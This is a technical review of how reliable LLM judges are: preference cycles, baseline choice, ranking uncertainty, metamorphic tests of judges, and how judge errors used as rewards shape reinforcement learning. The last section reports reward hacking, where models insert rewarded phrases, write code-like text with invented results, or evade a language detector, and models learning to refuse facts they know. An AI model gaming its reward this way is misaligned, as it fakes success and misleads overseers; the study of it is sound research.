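A ranking assumes that preferences are transitive, so that if A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. A judge's preferences can form a cycle in which C beats A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5 among long answers to the same question. If a coin toss decided each of the three comparisons, the rate would be 25%.

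Cycles between models can arise even if the judge is consistent on every prompt. Suppose the judge ranks the models A, B, C on a third of the prompts, B, C, A on another third, and C, A, B on the rest, perhaps because each model is best at a different kind of task. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each on two thirds of the prompts. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) traces the study of such cycles to Condorcet's 1785 work on voting.

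Many benchmarks save money by comparing every model with one fixed baseline and ranking the models by their win rates against it. In this example, the choice of baseline decides the order:

| Baseline | A's win rate | B's win rate | C's win rate | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 33% | 67% | C, A, B |
| B | 67% | 50% | 33% | A, B, C |
| C | 33% | 67% | 50% | B, C, A |

(The baseline gets 50% against itself.) Each model comes first with one baseline and last with another.

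The order can also depend on the baseline even when there is no cycle. If A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 70% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the head-to-head results give the order A, B, C, but ranking by win rate against C as the baseline puts B first.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether a judge's preferences between models are consistent, using 20 models on AlpacaEval. Their main judge, GPT-4-Turbo, saw each pair in both orders, and they averaged its preferences. The preferences were inconsistent on 8.5% of prompts for three models of similar strength and 4.0% for three models of very different strength. Most of these cases involved a near tie, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beat C. When Xu and colleagues stopped treating near ties as ties, strict cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C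 beats A, made up 2.9% and 0.2% of prompts, respectively.

Position bias seems to account for many of the inconsistencies. For 67 of the 68 inconsistent prompts involving the three similar models, swapping the answers changed at least one of the three preferences. An older judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, was inconsistent on 21 to 23% of prompts regardless of how similar the models were.

Xu and colleagues found no cycles in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among the 20 models when they averaged over all prompts, but a cycle did appear when they judged each pair only once, in a random order. The ranking still depended on the baseline, much as in the 55, 70 and 75% example. When they used each model in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models held the same position in all 20 rankings.

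### Comparing every pair

Xu and colleagues' remedy is a round-robin tournament, in which every model meets every other. They then score the results with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength βᵢ and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(βᵢ − βⱼ))).

Equal strengths give each model a 50% chance, and a lead of 0.7 gives the stronger one about 67%. The fitted strengths are those that make the observed results most probable, which means maximizing the sum of

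Wᵢⱼ ln P(i beats j)

over all ordered pairs, where Wᵢⱼ is the number of times i beat j. Xu and colleagues let a single comparison count as a fraction of a win, according to the judge's degree of preference.

When every pair meets equally often, ranking the models by strength gives the same order as ranking them by average win rate against all opponents. In the three-model cycle, each model averages 50%, so all three tie. In the example without a cycle, A averages 62.5%, B 60% and C 27.5%, so A comes first. The tournament prevents a single baseline from deciding the order, but it doesn't remove inconsistent preferences, and the result still depends on which models take part. Adding two near-copies of C would raise A's average to 66.25% and B's to 67.5%, putting B first.

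The tournament brought the ranking slightly closer to that of Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. Xu and colleagues report that Spearman's correlation, which compares the models' positions, rose from 95.0% to 96.4%. Kendall's correlation rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. For 20 models without ties it equals

1 − 2d/190,

where d is the number of pairs, out of 190, that the two rankings put in opposite orders. The gain therefore means that d fell from 17 to 13.

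Both of those rankings already included a correction for answer length. Without it, d was 35 with the fixed baseline and 30 with the tournament. For this judge, correcting this known bias fixed about four times as many pairs as switching from the fixed baseline to the tournament did.

A round-robin for 20 models needs 190 pairings instead of 19. Xu and colleagues also propose Swim, a version with fewer pairings, which places a new model by matching it with a few opponents of similar estimated strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes 5 pairings instead of 20, and the resulting rankings matched human votes almost as well as the round-robin rankings did.

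If even that is impractical, a mid-ranked baseline is better than a very strong or weak one. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 models as baselines on 750 prompts. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the strongest model, o3, was the worst baseline. It beat every other model on about 500 of the prompts, so those prompts gave almost no information about how the other models ranked. Kendall's correlation with the full round-robin ranking was 0.14 lower with o3 than with the best baseline, which means about 16 more of the 231 model pairs were in the wrong order. A ranking can therefore change with the baseline because some baselines make most prompts uninformative, and also because preferences are inconsistent.

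### Which differences can a ranking support?

For two systems compared head to head on n prompts without ties, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25/n). With 500 prompts this is 2.2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 4.4 points either way. A system that wins 53% of the comparisons may therefore be no better than the other, but a 56% win rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

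Comparing two systems through a baseline takes more prompts, because a prompt on which both get the same verdict doesn't separate them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that a tester needs 617 prompts with differing verdicts to have an 80% chance of detecting a 55 to 45 split among them. That means about 1,000 prompts in total with the most informative baseline and almost 1,400 with o3 as the baseline. A 60 to 40 split needs only 250 to 340 in total. For the ten models in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, gaps of less than 3 points on Arena-Hard or 0.2 points on MT-Bench were too small to show that one model was better.

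A large number of votes doesn't guarantee a clear winner either. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched for the votes with the most influence on Bradley–Terry rankings. On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 human votes changed which model ranked first, as did removing 9 of 49,938 verdicts from a model judge. Both human votes recorded a leading GPT-4 model losing to a model ranked below 40th. Such upsets have the most influence because a loss lowers a model's estimated strength more when its predicted chance of winning was high. Removing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing, but the result shows that the top two models were practically tied.

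A leaderboard can show such ties by giving each model a range of ranks. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) describes ranges built from tests between pairs of models. If two of ten models are significantly better than X and five are significantly worse, X ranks somewhere from 3rd to 5th. Ten models require 45 tests, so the tester also needs a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) also reports ranges of ranks, and on MT-Bench it leaves the order of 1st and 2nd, 5th and 6th, and 8th and 9th unresolved.

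These intervals account for chance but not for the judge's biases. *Pinned and Still Unstable* recommends at least five runs and judges from at least two families, and Xu and colleagues' results suggest also using both answer orders and more than one baseline. On several hundred prompts, a ten-point lead that persists across all of these changes is good evidence that model judges prefer one system. A lead of one or two points is best reported as a tie. Even a ten-point lead could come from a bias the judges share, such as a preference for long answers, so a claim that people would prefer the same system also needs human comparisons.

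## How can reversals be found when no correct answer is known?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and on some tasks people disagree about the right verdict. Without labels, a tester can still change an input in a controlled way and check whether the judge's verdicts before and after the change are consistent. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and used it on ordinary programs long before large language models existed.

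### Testing programs without an answer key

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a method for testing programs whose outputs are hard to check. One example is a program that finds the shortest route between two points on a network of two-way links. On a large network, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But the shortest distance from a to c must equal the shortest distance from c to a, so two different answers prove that the program has a bug. The program gave 34 from c to a but a different distance from a to c, because it overwrote its best distance so far without checking that the new one was shorter.

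The method can also find a bug when the first output is right. Another of their programs solves linear equations, and they gave it

x + 2y + 3z = 1, 2x + 2y + 3z = 1, 3x + 3y + 3z = 1.

A program for solving systems of equations correctly returned x = 0, y = 0, z = 1/3 for one system. Swapping the last two equations can't change the solution, but after the swap the program reported that there was no solution. Substituting the first solution back into the equations would not have revealed the bug.

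A metamorphic relation has the form

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the system under test. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are related in the way Rᵢ describes, the outputs must be related in the way Rₒ describes. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies, divide a test into four steps: choose a source input, transform it into a follow-up input, run the system on both, and check the relation. They also stress that a relation is only a necessary condition. A route program that gave every distance as zero would pass the reversal test every time.

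### Invariance and directional relations

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted the idea to language software in a tool called CheckList. An invariance relation requires the output to stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter. A directional relation requires the output to move a certain way, or at least not to move the opposite way. They applied both to Google's commercial sentiment classifier, using tweets addressed to airlines. Replacing one place name with another changed the classifier's prediction for 20.8% of tweets. Adding a phrase such as "You are lame" should not make a tweet more positive, but it raised the sentiment score by more than 0.1 for 34.6% of tweets.

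Swapping two answers is also an invariance test, and Ribeiro and colleagues used a version of it before language models were commonly used as judges. They tested two models that classified pairs of questions as duplicates or not. Swapping the order of the questions changed the classification for 4.4% of pairs with one model and 2.2% with the other.

For a judge that gives a pointwise score S(x), an invariance relation for layout could be

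|S(x′) − S(x)| ≤ ε,

where x′ is the answer x with extra blank lines. If the rubric rewards accuracy, a directional relation could be

S(x′) ≤ S(x) + ε,

where x′ is the same answer with a factual error inserted. The tolerance ε allows for the noise floor. In Yagubyan's trials, two single scores for the same answer differed with a standard deviation of about 0.85 points out of 10. If the noise is roughly normal, a tolerance of 1.7 points would produce false alarms on about 5% of invariance tests. It would also hide most one-point effects. Averaging nine runs of each version cuts the noise to a third, so a tolerance of about 0.6 would be enough.

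The directional relation above is weak, because a judge that missed the error and gave both versions a 7 would pass. A judge that gave every answer a 7 would pass every test of either kind. Requiring a minimum fall, S(x′) ≤ S(x) − δ, would catch both judges, but the tester must then justify the size of δ. To avoid this, the tester can require only that the average score over many damaged answers falls by more than noise would explain.

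### One test, from source text to failure

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes a tool that automates these steps for language models and gives an example with GPT-4o. The source text states that the area where a glacier forms is called a cirque, then asks which geological features glaciers form. The prompt tells the model to use only this information and to write "unknown" if it can't answer. The relation is that adding random spaces should not change the answer.

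GPT-4o answered "unknown" to the original text and "cirque" to the version with extra spaces. For free-form answers like these, the tool uses a small language model to measure similarity in meaning, and treats two answers as equivalent if they score above 0.8. These two don't, so the test fails. It would have passed if both answers had been "unknown" or both had been "cirque".

In this case, "unknown" was the right answer. Glaciers do carve cirques, but the passage doesn't state this, and the prompt excluded outside knowledge. The tool could detect the failure without determining which answer was correct.

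### Half a million tests

The largest study of this kind is *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* by Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025). They screened 1,024 papers, collected 191 relations and implemented 36 of them, then ran 561,267 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2. The tasks were answering questions about a passage, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, rating sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. None of these tasks involved judging another model's output, although rating sentiment is close to pointwise scoring.

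The average failure rate was 18%, ranging from 14% for GPT-4 to 21% for Hermes 2. Failure rates varied much more between relations than between models. Adding spaces broke the relation in 12% of tests and paraphrasing in 17%. Two relations about logical consistency almost never failed. But when the tests swapped two entities in a one-way relationship, such as parent and child, the models failed to reverse the relationship 80% of the time. An average failure rate therefore depends heavily on which relations the tester includes.

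Cho and colleagues examined more than 900 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults in the model. The most common false alarms came from transformations that changed the input too much or too little. One intended misspelling turned "What is the capital of Chile?" into a question about the "apitpul" of Chile, a word a reader might not recognise. Others came from the way the software compared outputs. A text can support both "son" and "successor" as correct relations between Charles I and Charles II, but the software treated different answers as a contradiction.

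Multiplying 18% by 62% gives an estimated real failure rate of about 11%. This estimate is rough because the hand check sampled every combination of model, task and relation equally, while the violations were concentrated in some relations.

Judges should produce fewer false alarms of the Charles I kind, since software can compare two scores or labels directly. On the task with three fixed labels, Cho and colleagues found no false alarms from comparing outputs. Bad transformations are easy to make and remain a problem for any judge. The survey, for example, changes "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" and expects the same sentiment label. That is reasonable with three labels, but a judge that scores sentiment from 1 to 10 should probably score the second sentence higher.

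Repeating a test doesn't expose a bad transformation. If a misspelling has made a question unreadable, the model will have trouble with it on every run. Cho and colleagues reran all 99,099 failed tests nine more times. Among the violations they had checked by hand, 46% of the false alarms caused by transformations failed all ten runs, compared with 21% of real faults. Across all the failed tests, 62% failed in at least six of the ten runs. The researchers conclude that random variation is not a major concern, although the other 38% passed at least half the time.

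### Which of the two outputs is wrong?

A broken relation, like a reversed verdict, shows that at least one output is wrong but not which one. The equation solver was right the first time and wrong the second, but a program with a different bug could fail the same test by being wrong the first time and right the second.

Cho and colleagues had correct answers for their source inputs but used those answers only to evaluate the method. The table shows how often the relation held when the original output was right and when it was wrong.

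| | Original output right | Original output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The original output was wrong in 10 of 21 cases (48%) when a relation broke and in 27 of 80 (34%) when it held (figures are rounded). A violation therefore made an error in the original output only moderately more likely. The tests also missed most errors. Overall, 37% of original outputs were wrong, and only about a quarter of those broke a relation. A model that makes a mistake on the source input often makes the same one on the follow-up.

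A violation is therefore a reason to review a judge's verdict, not to replace it with the opposite one. More follow-ups can help a little. If the judge picks the same winner for four paraphrases but a different one for the original, the original verdict is probably wrong, unless the paraphrases share some feature that misleads the judge.

The cause of a violation is also hard to locate. Terragni (2026) notes in *From Untestable to Testable* that a failed test in ordinary software usually leads to a particular piece of code, whereas with a language model the fault may lie in the prompt, the surrounding software or the model's training. He recommends starting with five to ten relations suited to the system and tracking the failure rate whenever the model or prompt changes. This is sensible even if some of the tests are bad, because the same bad tests are present in every run if the test set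 stays fixed. A jump in the failure rate from 12% to 20% then probably reflects a change in the judge.

### A ready-made set of tests for judges

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at RAND, a research organisation, to test judges. Given a judge and a benchmark, the software uses a language model to alter answers, then checks whether the judge gives each one the expected score. Some tests rewrite an answer so that the correct label reverses. Others paraphrase the answer, change its length, repeat it unchanged, or alter only its blank lines, spacing or indentation. The software can also write new answers for each grade on a scale and edit the records of AI agents.

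The four judges were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. Three of the benchmarks were PERSUADE (school essays graded from 1 to 6), and HarmBench and FORTRESS (both on harmful requests). The table gives the average share of expected scores across the judges.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copy | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Layout changes (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
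| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Reversed label | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

Layout changes were among the hardest tests. They had the three lowest averages on HarmBench and the lowest average on PERSUADE. On FORTRESS, the hardest test was the reversed label. Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout disturb judges more than changes in wording.

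The scores don't establish this, because they measure agreement with the expected label, not with the judge's earlier verdict. A judge that gave a grade-3 essay a 4 both before and after a layout change would fail the test even though its verdict was stable. The first row, for identical copies, gives some idea of how much of each score is unrelated to the change. On PERSUADE, judges gave the expected grade for only 37.5% of identical copies, about the same as for the layout changes, so there is no sign that layout affected essay grades. On HarmBench, layout scores were 6 to 18 points below those for identical copies, which is better evidence of an effect.

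The samples are too small to support much stronger conclusions. Most tests used ten items, so each item is worth ten points of a judge's score. A judge that gets five out of ten right has a 95% confidence interval for its accuracy of about 19% to 81%. By McNemar's test, a layout change would have to turn at least six right verdicts wrong, and no wrong ones right, for the fall in one judge's score to be significant. (HarmBench scores are mostly multiples of one fifteenth, so that benchmark probably had 15 items per test, not the ten that the paper describes.) In the much larger reWordBench study, extra spaces barely affected the accuracy of reward models.

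On the fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, the judges assessed records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet there, gave the expected verdict on 11 of 16 records edited to break the rubric, compared with 14 for each of the other judges. Gemini did worst on records edited to satisfy the rubric, giving the expected verdict on 12 of 16, compared with 15 for each of the others. People had to revise 14 of the 16 automatically edited records meant to break the rubric, largely because the editing model's safety training interfered.

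### Tests written for each judge

A ready-made test can be wrong for a particular judge. Suppose a tester adds relevant detail to a summary. A judge of concision should lower the score, because the summary is now longer than necessary. A judge of coverage should raise the score only if the detail is important and was missing before. A test that requires the score to stay the same when a summary gets longer would count both of these correct changes as errors.

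In *SANE* (Ludwick and Hsiao, October 2026), an AI agent works out the tests from each judge's criterion. The agent starts from six general requirements, such as that a score should rise as the measured quality increases. It reads the judge's instructions, code and sample inputs, lists the abilities the judge needs, and writes recipes for testing them. Each recipe specifies a change and its expected effect on the score. The agent then applies each recipe to real texts.

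For a toxicity judge, the agent decided that one necessary ability was recognising insults that contain no swearing. It took a neutral summary about a neighbourhood energy programme and added a sentence comparing the local association to a daycare room that needed large print and pictures. The expected relation was

S(insulting version) ≥ S(neutral version) − ε.

With a tolerance of 0.05, a judge that scores the neutral text 0.10 and the insulting one 0.02 fails. Because this is another weak directional relation, a judge that scores both texts 0.10 passes, even though it missed the insult.

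An automatically written test can go wrong in three ways, so Ludwick and Hsiao check three conditions. The recipe must suit the judge's criterion (A), the new text must actually contain the change (Z), and the expected effect must hold for that particular text (I). The probability that a test is valid is

P(A) × P(Z given A) × P(I given A and Z) = 0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57.

The agent wrote 133 recipes, which would give 1,330 tests at ten per recipe. The 108 suitable recipes account for 1,080 of these. About 765 of those 1,080 contained the intended change, and about 755 passed all three checks. Most of the loss came from texts that didn't make the change the recipe called for.

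The same calculation for RAND's harness gives 0.61, so SANE's automatic recipes were no more reliable than RAND's ready-made ones. But across judges of faithfulness, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity, SANE produced 77 validated test families and RAND's harness produced 21. A family is a recipe with its tests, and it counts as validated if at least six of the ten tests are valid. When Ludwick and Hsiao required all ten to be valid, SANE's lead shrank to 22 against 14.

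SANE found faults in 31 of its 77 test families, including some for every judge, while RAND's harness found faults in 10 of 21 and none for professionalism or toxicity. But a family counted as finding a fault if even one test failed, and each judge ran only once per input. If noise made a sound judge fail 5% of valid tests, a family of ten tests would record at least one failure 40% of the time. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, so an unknown share of these faults may be noise.

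A stronger result concerns the ranking of judges. Ludwick and Hsiao ranked 11 models as judges of faithfulness, meaning whether a summary sticks to its source, by the share of tests each one passed. They compared this order with the models' performance on FaithBench, where people had labelled the summaries. Spearman's rank correlation was 0.852 for SANE and 0.100 for RAND's harness. For n items without ties, it equals

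1 − 6D / (n(n² − 1)),

where D is the sum of the squared differences between each item's two ranks. With 11 models, 0.852 corresponds to a typical difference of about 1.7 places and 0.100 to about 4.2, close to the 4.5 expected from a random order.

Sample size may explain some of this gap, since SANE's ranking used 165 tests and the other used 55. At a pass rate of 80%, the standard error is about 3 points with 165 tests and 5 with 55, which is enough to reorder models with similar scores. Drawing 55 of SANE's tests at random and recalculating the correlation would show how much sample size matters. The comparison also covers only one criterion.

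### When a model checks the tests

SANE uses language models to find faults in language models. Claude Opus 5 wrote the tests, and three votes from GPT-5.2 decided which were valid. Repeated votes by one model do not remove its consistent errors. If GPT-5.2 misunderstands a criterion, it will approve a bad test, which a judge that understands the criterion will fail. It may also reject good tests for the same reason.

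Even a small error rate among the approved tests can matter when the judge is good. Suppose 5% of 200 approved tests are bad, and a judge fails all ten of these along with ten of the 190 good ones. Half of its 20 apparent faults then come from bad tests. Ludwick and Hsiao acknowledge that they have no human estimate of the panel's error rate.

The FaithBench comparison partly reduces the circularity, because its labels came from people and the ranking left out the models that wrote and checked the tests. If most of the faithfulness tests had been wrong, they would have been very unlikely to rank the judges so well. There is no comparable evidence for the other four criteria.

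Other studies have the same problem to some degree. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2 to paraphrase inputs and also tested it, and RAND's harness used Gemini 3 Pro to check tests before giving them to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The simplest remedy is for people to read a random sample of the failed tests. This takes far less work than labelling a benchmark, because the reader only has to decide whether the relation should have held. The sample should also include some tests that the checking model rejected, since good tests may be among them.

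### Which single verdicts can be trusted?

The tests above measure how reliable a judge is overall, but someone using its verdicts may want to know which ones to accept. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) estimates which verdicts to accept from how a panel of judges behaves, without using correct answers. Five open models compared pairs of answers from two benchmarks, LLMBar and LLMEval². Each model judged every pair in both orders under each of three rubrics: a standard one, a strict one, and one that told it to check the facts first. These six conditions gave 30 judgments per pair.

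Their model extends the margin model to several judges. The log-odds that judge j prefers answer A to answer B on item i under condition c are

aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise.

qᵢ is how strongly the panel prefers A, aⱼ is judge j's sensitivity to that preference, and bⱼ is the judge's general tendency to favor A. δ_c is the effect of the condition on all judges, and κⱼ_c is any extra effect on judge j.

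Three warning signs come from the fitted model. The first, U, is high when the panel as a whole has no clear preference. C is high when individual judges are unsure or disagree with what the rest of the panel predicts, and S is high when changing the order or rubric should shift the judges' probabilities a lot. After converting each sign to a percentile between 0 and 1, Ba and colleagues combine them as

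risk = 1 − [(1 − U)(1 − C)(1 − S)]^(1/3).

For one LLMBar pair, the percentiles were 0.84, 0.78 and 0.75, which gives a risk of 0.79. The panel had split three to two on this pair, and the majority was wrong.

S is the shift that the model predicts for an item with a given margin, not a count of the item's own reversals, so an item on which a swap has an unusually large effect won't necessarily stand out. The rubric changes are also not clearly neutral. If the more helpful answer contains a material error, a strict rubric that rejects any answer with such an error could justify a different winner.

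The table shows the error rate of the panel's majority verdicts before and after sorting them by risk. The other three benchmarks used existing judgments with fewer conditions. (The last column follows from the two before it.)

| Benchmark | Conditions | All verdicts | Safer half | Riskier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar | 6 | 37.1% | 23.8% | 50% |
| LLMEval² | 6 | 21.0% | 16.0% | 26% |
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 34.3% | 19.5% | 49% |
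| HaluEval | 1 | 19.4% | 7.9% | 31% |
| MMLU | 1 | 23.0% | 6.2% | 40% |

The safer half had fewer errors on every benchmark. Averaged across the five benchmarks and five ways of combining the judges' votes, accuracy rose by 4.6 points when Ba and colleagues kept the safest 80% of verdicts and by 12.2 points when they kept the safest half. The gain on LLMEval² was only about one error per test set. Each test set had 40 pairs, and the safer half contained about 3.2 errors instead of the 4.2 expected from a random half.

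The extra conditions may not be worth adding. The largest fall in errors was on MMLU, where the judges saw each question under only one condition. On LLMBar, the best simpler measure used only the five verdicts from the original condition and had an error rate of 26.5% in its safer half, compared with 23.8% for the full method with 30 judgments. On LLMEval², the figures were 17.0% and 16.0%. Someone who has already collected 30 judgments could also use them to improve the verdict itself, for instance by taking a majority over both orders.

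Abstaining on the riskier half of the pairs leaves them to human reviewers or leaves them unjudged. With 1,000 LLMBar pairs and reviewers who are always right, reviewing the riskier 500 would leave 119 errors, compared with 186 for a random 500. On LLMEval², it would leave 80 errors instead of 105, and about three quarters of the verdicts reviewed in the riskier half would already have been right. If the tester drops the risky pairs instead, the evaluation covers mostly easy comparisons.

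The method is weakest where the judges confidently agree on a wrong answer. Ba and colleagues looked at pairs where the panel gave one answer an average probability of at least 0.8. On LLMBar, the method gave a wrong verdict among these a higher risk than a right one only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 68% on Chatbot Arena, so the method detects some confident errors. LLMBar includes pairs designed to make the worse answer look better, and a judge that is misled under every condition gives no sign of uncertainty.

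The risk score also only ranks verdicts and doesn't give the probability that any of them is wrong. Accepting the safer half of verdicts left an error rate of 6% on MMLU and 24% on LLMBar, and a tester could not have predicted this difference from the scores. Estimating the error rate requires some correct answers, though not many. If people check 100 of the accepted verdicts and find 10 wrong, the error rate among all accepted verdicts is probably between 5% and 18%.

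## What does a model learn when an unstable judge supplies its reward?

A reversed verdict can misrank a finished model on a leaderboard. When verdicts are used for training, they also change the model. What the model learns depends less on how many verdicts are wrong than on whether its answers can cause the errors.

### How verdicts become rewards

A judge can label which of two answers is better. Developers can use these labels to train a model directly to produce answers like the preferred ones, or to train a reward model that scores new answers. In reinforcement learning, the model in training writes answers, a reward model or prompted judge scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more likely. In best-of-n selection, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model.

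Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the algorithm gives an answer with reward r the advantage

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely and the others less likely. Because only differences in reward within a group count, a judge that marks every answer a point too low does no harm. If all the answers in a group get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

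### A 20% error rate and a 2% error rate

Suppose a right answer should earn 1 and a wrong one 0, but the judge reverses each verdict at random with probability e. A right answer then earns 1 − e on average and a wrong one earns e, so the gap between them is

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

If random errors reverse 20% of an otherwise correct judge's verdicts, right answers earn an average reward of 0.8 instead of 1, and wrong answers earn 0.2 instead of 0. The gap between them shrinks to 60% of its original size. At 50% the gap disappears, and above 50% wrong answers earn more. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of reward errors, explains that the gap is 1 − f − m if the judge accepts a share f of wrong answers and rejects a share m of right ones. Random reversals weaken preference labels in the same proportion. If a judge prefers the better answer 90% of the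 time, reversing 20% of its verdicts at random lowers that rate to 74%, which cuts its distance from an even split from 40 percentage points to 24, or 60% of the original.

A systematic error can do much more damage at a much lower rate. Suppose a model's answers are 20% right, 78% wrong, and 2% wrong but with a stock phrase for which the judge adds 1.5 points. Otherwise the judge is perfect, so it misjudges only 2% of answers. Many training set-ups penalize the model for moving away from its starting version. With a standard penalty of strength β, the ideal result of training gives each answer a probability proportional to

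starting probability × exp(average reward / β).

The table shows the result for β = 0.2.

| Judge | Errors before training | Right answers after training | Wrong answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 97% | under 1% |
| Random reversals | 20% | 83% | under 1% |
| Bonus for the phrase | 2% | 45% | 54% |

Best-of-n selection has a similar effect. The judge with the bonus picks an answer with the phrase whenever the model produces one, which happens 8% of the time with four samples but

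1 − 0.98⁶⁴ ≈ 73%

of the time with 64. Drawing more samples makes the result worse. With random reversals, an answer picked at random from those the judge accepts is right 50% of the time, which is still much better than the model's original 20%.

The reversals described in earlier sections differ in whether the model can control what triggers them. A model can't choose whether its answer appears first or second, so if the order is random, position bias acts much like random error on close pairs. But a model can learn to put its final answer in a box, open with an apology, or adopt a style that the judge prefers.

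### Training on deliberately wrong rewards

Experiments mostly confirm that models can learn from randomly reversed rewards. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so right answers were rewarded 60% of the time and wrong answers 40%. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct.

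The formula predicts that reversing rewards only slows learning, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when the same researchers reversed 30% of them. Another study found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. A fixed training budget or a penalty for moving away from the starting model can turn slower learning into lower final accuracy, as in the table.

Results from Qwen models also need some caution. Random rewards raised one Qwen maths model's score on the same benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Researchers disagree about why, but the model may have seen the test questions before. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

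*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compares the effects of random and systematic reward errors on the same task. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, using rewards from a program that had the correct answers, and then built errors into that program. With correct rewards, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy.

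Wrongly rejecting right answers also only delayed learning, even when the program rejected everything written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic.

Wrongly accepting bad answers was more harmful. When the program accepted any answer close enough to the right one, it was soon accepting nearly everything, so the rewards within each group no longer differed and learning stalled. Egashira and colleagues also had the program accept any answer that contained a certain word. With a polite opening word, the model added the word and kept doing the sums, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. With a word associated with computer code, the model began writing code-like text with an invented result, and accuracy fell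 to 0.6%. (Gupta and Joshi give these three figures.)

The outcomes differed because the words tended to appear in answers of different quality. Egashira and colleagues calculated the average advantage, under correct rewards, of answers containing each of many short phrases. Rewarding a common phrase that tended to occur in bad answers led to collapse, while rewarding one that tended to occur in good answers led to a plateau.

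The error rate before training was a poor predictor of how well training went. In another test, the program accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. It made fewer errors at the start than when it accepted both kinds, but training went worse, probably because the rewards pushed the model's estimates in one direction.

### Twelve verdicts about old capitals

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested which errors carry over to questions outside the training set. In 814 runs, they trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or reply "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. In each run, they trained the model on 750 questions and tested it on about 750 others.

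Errors about single answers hardly carried over to new questions. A judge rewarded its own student's wrong answers more often than other judges did, by 34 percentage points on the training questions but only 3 points on new ones. The judge's knowledge also had little effect. Training with the correct answers, or with a much stronger judge, corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions.

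Errors about a whole kind of question did carry over. At its usual threshold, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B accepted 70 to 80% of the models' answers before training, including many wrong ones, so the models learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold until the judge accepted only 35%. The judge then rejected most of the correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Empire and Yugoslavia. For example, it gave Rome a 96% probability of being correct as the capital of the Roman Republic, but the new threshold was above 98%.

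The table shows the share of former-state capitals that each model knew before training but refused to give afterwards. None of these questions appeared in training.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 50% of answers | 15% | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepting 35% of answers | 82% | 98% |
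| Answer key with random rejections | 19% | 50% |

(In the last row, the models refused as many questions overall as the strict judges' students did.)

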